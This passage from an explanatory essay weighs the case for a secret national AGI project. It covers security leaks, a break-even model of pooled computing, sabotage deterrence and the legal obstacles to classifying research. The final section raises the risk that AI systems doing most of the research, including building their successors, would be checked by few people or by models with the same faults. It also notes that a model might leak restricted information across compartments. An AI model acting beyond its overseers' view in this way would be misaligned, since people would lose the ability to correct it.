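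Aschenbrenner, using a 10 percent slowdown as an example, argues that a country is better off working at 90 percent of full speed and keeping its discoveries than working at full speed and having them all stolen. How long a lead lasts depends on the size of the slowdown. If a project is four months ahead of a rival that would otherwise match its pace, a 10 percent slowdown would erase the lead in forty months, and a 40 percent slowdown would erase it in ten.

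Aschenbrenner's comparison also assumes that rivals get every advance without strict security and none with it. But Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, got through the Manhattan Project's security, and rivals can make discoveries of their own. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected the leading American companies to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked, with open models a couple of years behind. Two years later the best open-weight models trailed by months. Leaks may be part of the reason, but so is research done elsewhere, which security cannot prevent.

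### A break-even calculation

A small model shows how large the loss of productivity would have to be to cancel the gain from pooling. Suppose that

progress = Cᵃ × P,

where C is the amount of computing, P is how productively people use it, and a is a number between 0 and 1. A low value of a means that extra computing helps only a little. The model is an illustration, and nobody has measured a for a project of this kind.

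If four equal companies pooled their computing, C would be four times what one company had. If a is 0.4, progress would be 4⁰·⁴, or 1.74, times one company's rate. Productivity would have to fall to 1/1.74, or 57 percent, of its former level to cancel the gain.

| Assumed value of a | Pooled rate, compared with one company | Fall in productivity that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.32 times | 24 percent |
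| 0.4 | 1.74 times | 43 percent |
| 0.6 | 2.30 times | 56 percent |
| 0.8 | 3.03 times | 67 percent |

A slowdown of 10 percent would leave a clear gain in every row. But security also costs money that could have bought chips. If it took half the budget, the project would have only twice one company's computing. With a at 0.4, its advantage would shrink to 1.32 times, and a 24 percent fall in productivity (P) would cancel it. A fall that large does not seem outlandish, because the security rules, the bureaucracy and the loss of foreign staff would all reduce P together.

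The model compares the project with one company and leaves out the value of having four. If each company independently had a 20 percent chance of finding a certain breakthrough within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. A pooled project that backed a single approach would have 1.74 times one company's chance, or only 35 percent. A project that funded all four approaches could keep the 59 percent chance and share the answer internally at once. Real companies copy each other's ideas, so their chances are not independent and the true advantage of having four is smaller.

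### Sabotage and the nuclear comparison

Both calculations assume that rivals leave the project alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a government would try to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance through AI, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An openly declared race for AGI would invite such an attack, and a single site that used more power than New York would be easy to find.

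Aschenbrenner had already expected sabotage, and even attack, and saw these risks as another reason for government protection. Leaving the work with companies would not remove the danger, since a frightened government could attack their data centres too. The threat of sabotage is also a poor deterrent if nobody can tell how close a project is to success. Secrecy adds to that problem, because a rival that cannot see what the project is doing may assume the worst.

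Gibbons questions the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. She finds it useful as a warning against giving one person too much power, whether that person is a president who can launch missiles or a chief executive who can release a model. But unlike a missile, which does its damage directly, a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. She cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful general-purpose capability that the public can use and improve.

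Aschenbrenner points out that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, and he expects AI to follow the same path from government project to private industry. But when reactors took that path, follow-on invention lagged for more than a decade. Many other technologies with great military value, such as electricity and steel, never became secret national projects in the United States. The Pentagon buys these from ordinary industry and keeps only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber.

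Supporters of a classified national AI project generally expect that one AGI will soon be able to design decisive weapons almost unaided. Leaving such a system with a company would be much harder to defend than leaving companies to develop a general-purpose technology like electricity. If AI is more like electricity, agencies can buy models and keep only their own data and uses secret, as American agencies were mostly doing in 2026. A national project would also need a way to tell when its work was finished. The Manhattan Project could test a bomb in the desert, but researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI.

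### Classifying research the government did not pay for

A government can most easily make a company's research secret by agreement. The company signs a contract and its employees accept clearances, as Lockheed's did for CORONA. Legal problems arise when companies, universities or individuals refuse.

The main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which nuclear weapons information can be secret even if a private person worked it out. No equivalent law covers AI. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass one, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim such important new powers under old laws. Patent secrecy orders would not be enough, since they apply only to inventions that somebody tries to patent, and AI companies keep their best methods as trade secrets.

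A new law forbidding publication would then have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts presume that forbidding publication in advance, known as prior restraint, is unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 it persuaded a judge with a similar argument about an article on the hydrogen bomb. That argument would be harder to make about a paper on a better training method, because any danger would depend on what other people later built with it.

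Courts have not settled how far free-speech protection extends to software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed that the code was speech. The appeals court was more cautious about code that only a machine reads, and the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect algorithms but not model weights. If so, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop a professor from explaining how to train one. Both favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

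Classification would change less at the leading companies than it would have in 2017, because they already hide most of their methods. It would matter more to universities and open-weight developers, which still publish. It would also stop ideas from spreading when researchers changed jobs.

### Research with very few people

Most of the disadvantages of a secret project come from restrictions on people, so they would shrink if AI systems did most of the research. Copies of a model do not need background checks or have to attend conferences. The AI Futures Project expects such a project to need fewer people than earlier secret efforts at technology companies, which would make it easier to hide. Its leaders might then keep it secret for longer while the models built their own successors.

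In the break-even model, automation would probably raise *a*, because computing would replace some of the human work. If *a* were 0.8, pooling four companies would triple the rate of progress, and productivity would have to fall by 67 percent to cancel the gain. Evidence from past projects may therefore overstate how much secrecy would slow a heavily automated one.

Automation would also make compartments harder to maintain. A model that could read everything in the project could combine ideas across compartments, which would help the research, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it might reveal restricted information to people not cleared for it. Separate models for each compartment would avoid that, but they could not learn from one another, so ideas would again stay within compartments. At the fourth level of protection, staff could not use outside coding assistants, so the project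 would need its own strong model from the beginning.

Few people would be in a position to notice mistakes. The AI Futures Project expects officials to hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one could leak information. The few dozen people inside the project would be checking work that the models had largely done, perhaps faster than anyone could read it. They could use other models to help, but those might have the same faults.
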